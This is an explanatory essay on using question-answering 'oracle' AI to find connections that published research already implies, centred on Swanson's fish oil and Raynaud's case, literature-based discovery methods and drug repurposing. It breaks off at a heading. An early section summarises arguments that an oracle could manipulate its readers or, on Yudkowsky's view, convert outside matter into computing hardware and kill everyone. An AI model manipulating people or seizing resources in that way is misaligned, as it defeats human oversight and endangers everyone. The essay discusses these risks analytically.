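# Using advanced AI as an oracle to find solutions that human knowledge already contains but nobody has connected

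## What an AI oracle is and what unconnected knowledge is

In AI safety, an oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. The term "undiscovered public knowledge" comes from library science, where the information scientist Don Swanson used it in 1986 for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn. Some problems may stay unsolved because the pieces of the answer lie in fields whose researchers do not read each other's work. An oracle trained on the writings of all those fields might put the pieces together if someone asked. People would then check the answer and decide what to do with it.

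### Oracles and agents

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk. Oracles are usually contrasted with agents, which are AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a hospital wants a treatment for some disease. An agent with that goal might order compounds, write to clinics, hire a laboratory and change its plan as results come in. An oracle would only give a written answer, and people would decide what to do with it.

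Whether a current AI system is an oracle or an agent depends mostly on what people connect it to. A large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce text) works much like an oracle when someone types a question and reads the reply. The same model works as an agent when someone gives it a browser, a budget and a task to finish. So "oracle" describes a way of using a system as much as a kind of system, and people can stop using it that way whenever it becomes inconvenient.

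The hope that oracles would be safer comes from a worry about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that such a system would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed, and that fixing this in general had proved harder than expected. Restricting the system to answering questions avoids part of the problem, because a bad answer mostly does harm through what people do with it, and they can check it, ask again or decide not to act. *Thinking inside the box* still concludes only that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI and remains potentially dangerous. An oracle can affect the world through its answers, since it could manipulate its readers, and some answers come true only because people read and act on them.

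Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, went further and argued that an oracle would be an agent anyway. According to LessWrong's summary of the argument, very few of the many things a system could believe are correct, so it needs some process to select the correct ones. That process is an optimizer with correct beliefs as its goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so a capable enough oracle would have a reason to turn all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

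Training selects a model's parameters because they predict text well, but we can't infer from this whether the trained model prefers a future in which its predictions are better. This looks like an empirical question about what training produces, and the definition of an oracle can't settle it.

In a taxonomy described in the same entry, Luke Muehlhauser separates oracles with their own goals from systems that merely compute answers. He divides the second group into "advisors", which answer questions about what people ought to do, and "question-answerers", which don't. A safe advisor needs a full account of human values. Looking for unconnected knowledge mostly calls for a question-answerer, because questions such as "Which substances make blood less viscous?" are about facts. According to the entry, an advisor and a question-answerer may be hard to tell apart in practice.

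### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, not a physician. His best-known case concerns Raynaud's disease, in which cold or emotional upset makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up. Eugene Garfield's *Linking literatures* (1994) retraces how he searched the literature. While reading about the disease in medical indexes, Swanson noticed that the subheading "blood" was important. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, a few reports described patients with unusually viscous blood and red cells that deformed less easily than normal. Swanson then searched for articles about anything that changes those properties, excluding titles that mentioned Raynaud's, and found fish oil. He used a citation index, a database of which papers cite which, to check that nobody had already connected the two subjects.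 He also read both sets of papers to see whether the connection made medical sense.

*Enriched knowledge representation in biological fields* (Pu, Beck and Verspoor, 2025) lays out the argument that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Papers on Raynaud's linked successful treatment to lower blood viscosity, less platelet aggregation (clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot) and lower vascular reactivity (roughly, how readily vessels constrict). Papers on fish oil reported that eating it has these same effects. Anyone who read both sets of papers would suspect the connection, but nobody had published it.

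Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on similar blood changes and Raynaud's, and found virtually no references from either group to the other. The two groups also shared no references, other papers did not cite them together, and their index terms showed no statistical association.

It is debatable how isolated the two literatures were. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter on *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures*, suggested that a third body of papers, on blood, might connect them by a longer chain than Swanson had looked for. That would weaken the claim that they were isolated, but not the claim that the hypothesis was unpublished. A stronger objection is that specialists were already trying a different oil, so the gap Swanson bridged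 was smaller than it looks in most retellings. *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (Belch, Shaw and colleagues, 1985) reported a double-blind trial in which 11 of 21 patients took twelve capsules of the oil a day for eight weeks. Their reasoning differed from Swanson's. The oil contains a fatty acid from which the body makes prostaglandin E1, which doctors had been giving to Raynaud's patients intravenously.

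Some retellings also credit a computer. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, attributes the discovery to Arrowsmith, a program that lists the words two sets of article titles share. Swanson himself said he used trial and error, and he outlined the systematic method behind the program only in 1991. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, later recovered the link with the help of word statistics from database records, but they already knew what they were looking for.

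### The ABC model

The general pattern is now called the ABC model. In this example, A is fish oil, B is the changes in the blood and vessels, and C is relief from Raynaud's. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, then the link from A to C is a hypothesis to test. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) sets two conditions on the literatures. They should be complementary, so that together they yield something neither yields alone, and noninteractive, so that neither cites the other and no other paper cites both. Noninteraction suggests that nobody has noticed the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because someone may have thought of it and never written it down. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this, since they are studying the printed record and make no claim about what people have thought but not published.

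The inference is weaker than the notation makes it look. "Fish oil lowers viscosity" and "lower viscosity helps" describe tendencies at certain doses in certain people. Fish oil might lower viscosity too little to matter, or it might have another effect that cancels the benefit. A chain can also mislead, as in one of Swanson and Smalheiser's own cases. Clinical and epidemiological studies suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but an intermediate link they traced implied that it could make patients' cognition worse. Different choices of B gave opposite predictions for the same A and C. Swanson and Smalheiser write that joining two literatures is meant to draw attention to an association worth investigating, and that it doesn't prove one. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, likewise holds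 that independent experiments, such as clinical trials, still have to follow.

Undiscovered public knowledge also takes other forms. In an essay published by the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues mention articles that no living person has read, hypotheses in one paper that were tested in another without anyone noticing, and different kinds of evidence on one question, such as case reports and population studies, that nobody has brought together. Each of these can contain a missing connection, meaning a link between published findings that nobody has stated, even though it would matter to a problem.

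### What the trial found

A clinical trial soon tested Swanson's hypothesis. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. Neither the patients nor the assessors knew who was taking which. The fish oil supplied about 6.6 grams of omega-3 fatty acids a day. At the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, the researchers put patients' hands in water as cold as 10°C, measured blood pressure and flow in a finger, and timed how long the flow took to stop. Everyone took olive oil for the last five weeks.

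In the fish oil group, the median time to an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes at six weeks (p = 0.04). Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. At the start, the researchers could provoke attacks in 11 of these patients on fish oil and 9 on olive oil. Later, they could not do so in 5 of the fish oil patients and 1 of the olive oil patients. In the coldest bath, finger blood pressure in patients with primary Raynaud's was also higher with fish oil than with olive oil (p = 0.02).

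Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, presented this as support for his method, and he and Smalheiser later called it a successful prediction. Wren calls it proof, which is too strong. The trial was small, and its main measurements came from a cold-water test in a laboratory, which doesn't directly measure how often attacks disrupt people's lives. DiGiacomo and colleagues give p = 0.05 for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9, but Fisher's exact test, a common choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16 on the counts alone. The trial found no benefit in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma, but this evidence is also weak because at most a dozen patients had that form. Measurements of finger pressure and blood flow can't show whether fish oil worked through viscosity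 and platelets, as Swanson's chain required, or in some other way.

It is also unclear how much Swanson's work influenced the trial. The abstract doesn't mention him and gives a different rationale, that omega-3 fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. The first results appeared in April 1988, so a 17-week trial must have begun by the end of 1987. If the clinicians reached the idea on their own, that supports the idea but weakens the case that Swanson's search was needed, since the connection would have become known within a couple of years anyway.

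Twenty years later, fish oil had not become an established treatment. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomized trials of nine kinds of therapy, including three trials of essential fatty acids, and found no significant effect for the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality and dated from before 1990, so the result does not settle whether Swanson's hypothesis was right. In the field's most famous success, then, a search of the literature produced a sensible new hypothesis that one small trial partly supported.

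### Four things an oracle may return

An oracle asked to solve a problem may return a published solution, a combination of published findings, a new solution, or an error that looks like one of these. For example, someone with an oracle in 1986 could have asked it what might help people with Raynaud's disease.

| What comes back | What it might have looked like |
|---|---|
| A solution already published | A treatment that specialists had tested and reported, perhaps in a journal the asker never reads |
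| A combination of published findings | Fish oil, by way of its effects on the blood |
| A new solution | A drug that acts on a mechanism no paper had described |
| An error | A citation to a fish oil trial that nobody ran, or a chain whose two halves use the same word for different things |

*Untangling Text Data Mining*, an essay on extracting discoveries from text, argues that retrieving a document is not a discovery, because the document's author must already have known what it contains. That is right about credit, but a patient has no reason to care whether a treatment is new or was found in an old paper. Existing solutions can also go unnoticed. Several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were considered open for years after someone had solved them. The distinction still matters for judging the oracle, because finding a forgotten paper shows that a system can search, but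 not whether it can reason from one field to another.

Errors are the hardest of the four to deal with because a false connection reads just like a true one. Bekhuis notes that Swanson and Smalheiser already worried about literatures that seem linked only because all of medicine shares a vocabulary. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a trade-off in which, other things being equal, a hypothesis that departs further from current knowledge is more surprising but less likely to be true. The most exciting answers therefore need the most checking.

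AI has already found new solutions. In 2023 FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic checker scores them, found a cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Unconnected knowledge is therefore one source of answers among several, and it doesn't limit what AI can do. Its practical advantage is that people can look up the component findings, which are already in print.

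### Obscurity and difficulty

Swanson and Smalheiser argue that there is a lot of unconnected knowledge because of how science specializes. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into more specialties, each small enough to follow. The number of pairs of specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties, and nobody has the job of reading across most of those pairs. With n specialties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 specialties make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 make 1,999,000.

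The arithmetic gives only the number of places to look, though, and most pairs of specialties may have no useful connection. Wren found that possible links are extremely abundant, but this is because a few very common terms connect nearly everything. "Blood" alone appeared in 17.5 percent of the almost 13 million medical records he analyzed. By contrast, Smalheiser and colleagues count only about 25 specific hypotheses published by the main research groups in the field over more than three decades. Good connections may be rare, but it is also plausible that few people have looked, since Smalheiser and colleagues report that biomedical researchers have made little use of the tools.

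The fish oil case doesn't show which of these readings is correct. The reasoning was easy once someone had read both sets of papers, so the hypothesis had remained unpublished because of obscurity. But it did not solve Raynaud's disease. Putting hard problems to an oracle in this way would be justified by a stronger claim, which needs testing, that some of them remain open because of obscurity rather than difficulty, so making the connection would go most of the way to solving them.

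## Choosing a problem that a missing connection could solve

Before putting a hard problem to an oracle, people should ask why nobody has solved it. Swanson's kind of search helps only when the findings exist and nobody has connected them. Many problems persist for other reasons, which an oracle can write about fluently without removing. Perhaps nobody has made the decisive measurement, the experiment takes ten years, no company would profit from the remedy, or the people involved want different things.

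### Six questions

These questions, asked in order, help to separate the cases.

1. Does a remedy that works already exist? If so, the shortage is in delivery, money or willingness, and a search will mostly rediscover the remedy.
2. Do the people who would have to act agree on what they want? If they don't, a new fact may change some minds, but it can't choose between their goals.
3. Has anyone already measured and published the facts that an answer would depend on? If not, someone has to collect data or run experiments first.
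4. Do those facts lie in literatures with few readers in common? If one community has read all of them for decades and still has no answer, the problem is probably difficult rather than obscure.
5. If a promising connection turned up, who would pay to test it and put it to use, and how long would that take?
6. What would count as a solution, and who could recognize it?

Raynaud's disease in 1986 fits these criteria well. Doctors had no cure, everyone wanted fewer attacks, the relevant papers were in print but nobody had connected them, and a small trial could test the connection.

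The question about published facts rules out problems that depend on private knowledge or practical skill. *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay from Elicit, which makes AI research tools, distinguishes forgotten papers from knowledge that institutions keep private and from skills that people learn only by practice. An oracle trained on public text may have little information about a chemical company's failed experiments, or about how a good technician keeps a cell culture alive.

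If few people read both literatures, a connection between them is easy to miss, and few people can judge it once someone proposes it. A good experiment reduces the need for such experts, because a doctor can count a patient's attacks without understanding platelets. No such experiment exists for "How can humanity end poverty?", so a skeptic could reject any answer to it.

### Specialization

Swanson blamed specialization for unmade connections, and the economist Benjamin Jones found the same specialization among inventors. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) starts from the observation that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, so each generation has to learn what earlier ones found before it can add anything. As knowledge grows, people can study for longer or learn a narrower area.

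Jones looked at 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and traced birth dates for about 56,000 inventors. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch technical fields between patents. He also estimated how much earlier work lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, teams were larger and solo inventors switched fields less often. Yet the age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones's explanation is that people choose fields partly by expected income, so they won't study much longer in one field than in another for the same reward. In fields with more to learn, they learn a smaller share of it.

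We would expect this narrowing to leave connections unmade. Teams can compensate, but only if somebody knows which specialists to invite, and nobody will know that if nobody suspects the connection. Still, Jones's data show that inventors are becoming narrower, not what they missed as a result. The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find for this reason. New ideas may instead face growing barriers to becoming products, or scientific institutions may be wasting their extra money. In either case, finding more ideas would leave much of the problem unsolved.

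*Large Knowledge Models* (2025), an essay proposing AI systems that would integrate all public knowledge, makes the bolder claim that when knowledge is fragmented, people can miss possibilities and therefore the policies that depend on them. One of its examples is monitoring that would improve security with little loss of privacy, which would draw on cryptography, software security, institutional design and sensors. The claim is plausible, but the essay argues from examples and doesn't estimate how often policies are missed this way.

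### Outsiders in problem-solving contests

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) provides better evidence that people outside a field can solve its problems. It examines InnoCentive, a website where companies offered prizes for solving research problems. Twenty-six firms posted 166 problems, most of which their own scientists had tried to solve, in some cases for years. Each posting explained the problem in two or three pages and gave the firm's criteria for judging solutions. The average prize was about $30,000. On average, 241 people opened a problem's full description and about 10 submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 problems (29.5 percent) solved.

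Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the 993 people who had submitted something and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated the problem from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). After a statistical correction for who chose to enter, each point further from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent. Women were also more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the different perspectives of people the scientific establishment has marginalized, though only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

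The effect of distance is modest, and the evidence for it is limited. Solvers judged their own distance from the problem, and the result weakened to p = 0.11 when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded team entries. The firms' own specialists had already attempted most of the problems, so the sample probably lacked problems that insiders find easy. The contests are therefore evidence for looking outside a field after its insiders have failed, but not for preferring outsiders from the start.

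Of the winners, 72.5 percent said they had relied at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. So part of the answer often existed somewhere the firm's scientists hadn't looked, although losing entrants reported much the same reliance on earlier work. The winners also don't seem to have been generalists, since people who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. This fits specialists who apply their own field's methods to another field's problems, like the physicist in one case Jeppesen and Lakhani mention, who used electromagnetism to solve what a firm had taken for a chemistry problem. A model trained on every field's papers might do this often, provided that it knows each field well enough to have a specialist's methods.

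All of these problems came with stated criteria and a firm able to test the entries. Even so, about 70 percent stayed unsolved.

### When answers are not what is scarce

Many public problems have no such criteria. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued this in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), which contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, which include nearly all questions of public policy. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people's descriptions of it depend on what they would do about it. Someone who blames poverty on weak regional economies will collect different facts from someone who blames poor schooling. Nothing marks a wicked problem as finished, so work on it ends when money or patience runs out. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and planners can't test them harmlessly, because even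 a mistaken freeway changes a city for decades.

If Rittel and Webber are right, no literature contains the solution to poverty, however well an oracle reads it. The natural reply is to divide the problem, and Jeppesen and Lakhani cite Herbert Simon's observation, also from 1973, that most real problems are "nearly well structured", meaning that people have formalized them enough to split them into parts for specialists. Rittel and Webber could answer that choosing the parts already takes a side on what the problem is. This seems correct, and it is a reason for people to divide the problem themselves, openly, before they consult an oracle. SCAI's *Solving Scientific Problems*, a discussion paper from a Singapore conference on AI, calls climate change "ultimately solvable" and gives carbon sequestration as an example of a helpful advance, but sequestration is a fairly tame part of climate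 change compared with deciding who should pay for it.

Tame problems can also have bottlenecks that no answer removes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists five limits on what greater intelligence can achieve in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024):

- The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
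- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do, sometimes for good reasons.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Suppose, for example, that output is the harmonic mean of intelligence I and everything else P, or Y = 2IP/(I + P). When both equal 1, output is 1. If P stays at 1, output stays below 2 however large I becomes.

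Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, because over time intelligence can find ways around the other limits, for example by developing cell models to replace slow animal experiments. But the AI he describes orders materials, directs laboratories and works alone for weeks. He says it "does not just passively answer questions". An oracle only answers questions, so these limits constrain it more, and people have to find the ways around them.

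He also suspects that people could make hundreds of discoveries like CRISPR gene editing if they were better at connecting what biologists already know. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, yet took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The example is weaker than it looks, because researchers described the unusual DNA repeats in 1987 but did not show experimentally until 2007 that they defend bacteria against viruses. For most of the 25 years, an essential finding was missing that better reading could not have supplied.

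One critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating them as permanent, but a person choosing a problem now still has to wait for the cells to grow. In 2026, Amodei emphasized human limits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

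### Drug repurposing

Drug repurposing, which means using an existing drug for a disease it isn't approved to treat, is probably the clearest example of a problem that a missing connection could solve. According to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), only about 4,000 of about 18,000 recognized diseases have a drug approved in the United States. Few companies look for new uses of old drugs because 80 percent of approved drugs are off patent, so a company that paid for the research would have competitors selling the same drug.

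David Fajgenbaum, a doctor and co-founder of Every Cure, a nonprofit launched in 2022, has been in remission from Castleman disease for more than 11 years after trying sirolimus, a drug for kidney transplant patients, on himself. His uncle's later case is an example of a missing connection. In 2016 the uncle had angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels, and doctors gave him three months to live. Fajgenbaum found a little-noticed 2013 paper that reported high levels of a protein called PD-L1 in several angiosarcoma patients. Doctors already treated other cancers with pembrolizumab, which blocks the receptor that PD-L1 binds to. A test found high PD-L1 in the uncle's tumor too, he took the drug, and nine years later he was still free of cancer. One recovery can't establish how often a treatment works, but US cancer guidelines now include the drug for angiosarcoma.

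Every Cure's software now scores every drug against every disease, about 75 million pairs, whereas most repurposing projects start from one disease or one drug. According to *Every Cure turning old drugs into new hope*, an interview published by Elsevier, this takes about 17 hours, down from roughly 100 days at the start. The University of Pennsylvania's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project* adds a way to pick candidates by how much good a treatment would do.

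Progress is much slower after the scoring. Every Cure's medical team had assessed about 8,000 candidates, or roughly one pair in 9,000, at a rate of more than 1,000 a month. These led to 99 medical reviews, 16 deeper reviews, 11 endorsements by scientific advisers and 9 active programs, and some of the ideas came from experts rather than the software. Testing a small number of ideas may also cost more than building the system that ranks millions of them. RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026) reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, had earlier awarded $48.3 million to develop the scoring platform. The new money, spread over three years, will pay for laboratory studies of at least 20 candidates and clinical trials of 10.

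Drug repurposing therefore does well on the questions about published facts and separate literatures, and clinical trials give it a clear standard of success. It does badly on the question of who will pay. AI has made it much cheaper to look for links, which helps because nobody was paying people to look, but each trial still needs a funder. Even after someone has found the connection and studies have shown that the repurposed drug is effective, market failures can keep it from wide use. Every Cure calls such drugs "Unsung Heroes".

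### Oral rehydration therapy

The same is true of childhood diarrhea, on a far larger scale. Diarrhea kills mainly through dehydration. A drink of clean water, glucose and salts prevents most of those deaths, and a packet of the salts costs well under a dollar. In 1971 the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis used the drink in a crowded camp for refugees from what became Bangladesh, where he didn't have enough intravenous fluid. Deaths among patients fell from about 30 percent to under 4 percent. This wasn't a controlled trial, but later research confirmed that the treatment works. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that diarrhea still kills about 444,000 children under five each year, and fewer than half of children with diarrhea receive the salts.

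An oracle asked how to stop these deaths would probably recommend oral rehydration, correctly, but health workers have known this for half a century. The question might have been worth asking in the early 1960s. The biochemist Robert Crane proposed in 1960 that the gut absorbs sodium together with glucose, and doctors in Dhaka and Calcutta took most of the decade to show that cholera patients could drink much of the fluid they needed. A problem can therefore change category, and the test's result applies only to a particular date.

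A better question now is why health workers don't give out the salts. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues studied this in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (2024), an experiment with more than 2,000 private health care providers in 253 Indian towns. Actors posed as parents of a sick child. When the actors said they wanted the salts, providers prescribed them 27 percentage points more often. Guaranteeing providers a supply raised prescribing by only 7 points. Wagner and colleagues estimate that providers' belief that patients don't want the salts explains 42 percent of the failure to prescribe them, compared with 6 percent for lack of stock and 5 percent for financial incentives. Nobody had this useful knowledge until the researchers sent actors into clinics, and no combination of papers already published would have settled the question.

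### Antibiotic resistance, part by part

Larger problems, such as antibiotic resistance, usually mix these cases. Murray, Ikuta and colleagues estimated in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The question "How do we stop antibiotic resistance?" is too broad to put through the test, but its parts can be tested separately.

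| Part of the problem | Main obstacle | What an oracle could add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new classes of antibiotic | Difficulty, and slow experiments | Candidates for laboratories to test |
| Finding uses for old drugs, drug combinations and phages | Partly missing connections | Links between scattered reports |
| Paying companies to develop antibiotics | Incentives | Little, since governments already know several payment schemes |
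| Reducing overuse in clinics and on farms | Incentives, and disagreement over who should bear the cost | Comparisons of what other countries have tried |
| Learning how common resistance is in poor countries | Missing data | Very little until someone takes samples |

Developers of new antibiotics have severe difficulty making money from them. The company Achaogen won US approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, which is good medicine but leaves the developer with few sales. An oracle could find more antibiotics, but their developers would still have few sales.

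Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, look more promising for a search. Doctors in Georgia and elsewhere in the Soviet Union treated infections with them for decades and published many of their results in Russian or Georgian, which few Western specialists read. Many of the reports lack control groups, so they are weak evidence that the treatment works, but they may contain useful leads. Someone could ask an oracle which reports, in any language, describe phages that make resistant bacteria sensitive to an antibiotic again. A microbiologist could check a good answer within days by growing the bacteria with the phage and the drug. Testing the combination in patients would take years, and a public or charitable funder would have to pay for it because natural phages are hard to patent.

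## Searching published knowledge for missing connections

Literature-based discovery is information scientists' term for the methodical search of published work for missing connections. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it among the early ways of getting machines to help form hypotheses, along with programs that inferred the structure of molecules or fitted equations to data. Someone looking for phages that make resistant bacteria sensitive to an antibiotic again can now type the problem into a large language model. The older methods still help to explain the task because they take it one visible step at a time, and newer systems make most of the same choices where users can't see them.

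### Open and closed search

In open search, the searcher enters one term, such as "Raynaud's disease". The program finds the middle terms (the Bs of the ABC model) that papers link to it, then finds what else papers link to those, and returns a list of candidates for the other end of the connection. In closed search, the searcher enters both ends, say "Raynaud's disease" and "fish oil", and the program looks only for middle terms that link them. *EpiphaNet* treats open search as a kind of abduction, reasoning towards a hypothesis that would explain something. According to *Predicting implicit concept embeddings for singular relationship discovery*, closed search can also help explain a correlation people have already noticed.

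Closed search is much easier, but the searcher has to start from a suspected link. Someone who hopes for a link will usually find shared words that seem to support it. Open search doesn't require a suspected link, but it can produce a list thousands of entries long. Swanson found the fish oil connection mostly through open search.

His program Arrowsmith could do both. As Swanson and Smalheiser describe it, a closed search went like this:

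1. The user searched Medline, a database of medical papers, for titles about A and separately for titles about C.
2. The program listed every word that appeared in both sets of titles.
3. It deleted any word on a stoplist of about 5,000 words that were too general to help.
4. For each remaining word, it displayed the matching titles from both sets, and the user looked for an argument that joined them.

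Swanson and Smalheiser deliberately left the last step, recognizing which links are meaningful, to people. They thought it required expertise in the subject and was hard to automate because ordinary language is ambiguous. Language models have since made that ambiguity much less of an obstacle.

A title usually names a paper's main subject, so words shared between titles are fairly likely to matter, but searching only titles misses findings that appear only in the body of a paper. Smalheiser and colleagues report that much of the field's research has been about such design choices, including whether to search titles, abstracts or full texts, and whether a middle term should be a word or an entry in a standard vocabulary. Some later tools look for longer chains, with two or more middle terms. Another, called Mine the Gap!, instead lists pairs of topics that a field often studies separately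 but has never discussed in the same article.

### Filtering and ranking the middle terms

Even after the stoplist is applied, two literatures can share too many words to check one by one. *Simulation of Swanson's Literature-Based Discovery*, a study of anandamide (a cannabinoid that the body makes) and stomach cancer, gives the Arrowsmith settings it used to shorten the list. The researchers kept only terms in certain categories, such as genes, chemicals and physiology. They dropped terms that appeared fewer than five times in either literature, terms that had first appeared more than ten years earlier, and terms with a cohesion score below 0.1. A score that low roughly means that the papers using the term had little else in common.

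These rules are sensible, but any of them could remove the answer. If Swanson's 1986 search had allowed only middle terms less than ten years old, it would have excluded "blood viscosity", which doctors had used for decades. The rule about rare terms is also risky, because only a few reports described unusually viscous blood in Raynaud's patients.

Other filters use the relationship stated between two things in a paper, rather than the appearance of both words. Smalheiser and colleagues describe two examples. SemBT uses relations that software extracts from papers, and Influence Search gives a link more weight if many documents state it and less if they hedge. Without these relations, a filter could not distinguish a substance that raises blood viscosity from one that lowers it, because both share the same middle term.

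The program then has to rank the remaining candidates. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* reports where several methods ranked the known answers to five of Swanson's cases in open search. One neural network had a median rank of 4, so the answer was near the top in most cases. Its mean rank was 3,721, and the mean and spread together imply that nearly all of this came from a single case, in which the right answer ranked roughly 18,600th. Nobody reads that far down a list, so in practice that search failed, and a searcher who didn't already know the answer would have had no way to tell. Another network reduced the mean to 1,013, but its median was about 18.

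### Fifty million pairs

Ranking is hard because there are so many pairs. A vocabulary of 10,000 concepts, which is small for medicine, produces about 50 million pairs, and nearly all of them are meaningless, such as a plant pigment and a broken wrist.

Requiring a middle term does little to narrow the search. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 concepts and papers link each one to 200 others. A starting term then has 200 middle terms and 200 × 200 = 40,000 two-step paths, an average of four per concept. Nearly every concept is connected to the starting term through something, so a searcher learns almost nothing from finding a path.

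Even a good filter returns mostly bad pairs when good pairs are rare. If one pair in 10,000 is worth testing, a set of about 50 million pairs contains about 5,000 good ones. A filter that keeps 90 percent of the good pairs and rejects 99 percent of the others would return 4,500 good pairs and about 500,000 bad ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the pairs it returned would be worth testing.

In *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026) used a vocabulary of 317,547 biomedical entities, which make about 50 billion pairs. Of the pairs that had never appeared together, only about one in 105,000 appeared together in the later literature they checked. Smalheiser and colleagues describe the whole problem of literature-based discovery as one of filtering.

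### Word embeddings

In the 2010s researchers began to replace lists of shared words with a measure of distance. A word embedding is a list of numbers assigned to a word by a program, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, made embeddings from about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. They used Word2vec, which learned to predict the words near a given word and in doing so gave each of about 500,000 words a list of 200 numbers. If the vectors u and v are the lists for two words, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

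Although nobody gave the program any chemistry, it placed five other battery cathode materials closest to lithium cobalt oxide, a well-known one. Simple arithmetic also solved about half of the analogies. For example, taking the numbers for "ferromagnetic", subtracting those for the alloy NiFe and adding those for IrMn gave a result close to "antiferromagnetic", the correct answer.

Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric" (a thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into electricity), then kept those that had never appeared in an abstract with that word or its close relatives. One compound of cesium, silver, gallium and selenium ranked third because it appeared with words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also surround known thermoelectrics. This is the ABC model with many weak middle terms added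 together instead of one strong one. It can find resemblances that no single shared word would reveal, but it loses the chain of reasoning that links the terms. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so an embedding may show that fish oil and viscosity are related without showing whether fish oil raises or lowers viscosity.

Physical calculations supported the predictions. The power factor is one component of how well a thermoelectric works. Its average computed value was 40.8 microwatts per centimeter per kelvin squared for the top ten predictions with available data, compared with 17.0 for known thermoelectrics and 11.5 for all the candidates.

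Tshitoyan and colleagues also ran a time-slice test. They trained a separate embedding on the abstracts available at each of 18 dates from 2001 to 2018, then checked the top 50 predictions from each against the later literature. The predicted materials were eight times as likely as random unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. Of the top five predictions from the abstracts available before 2009, researchers reported one in 2012, and it became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Reports on two others took eight or nine years to appear. Nobody had studied the last two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

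### Looking where researchers are unlikely to look

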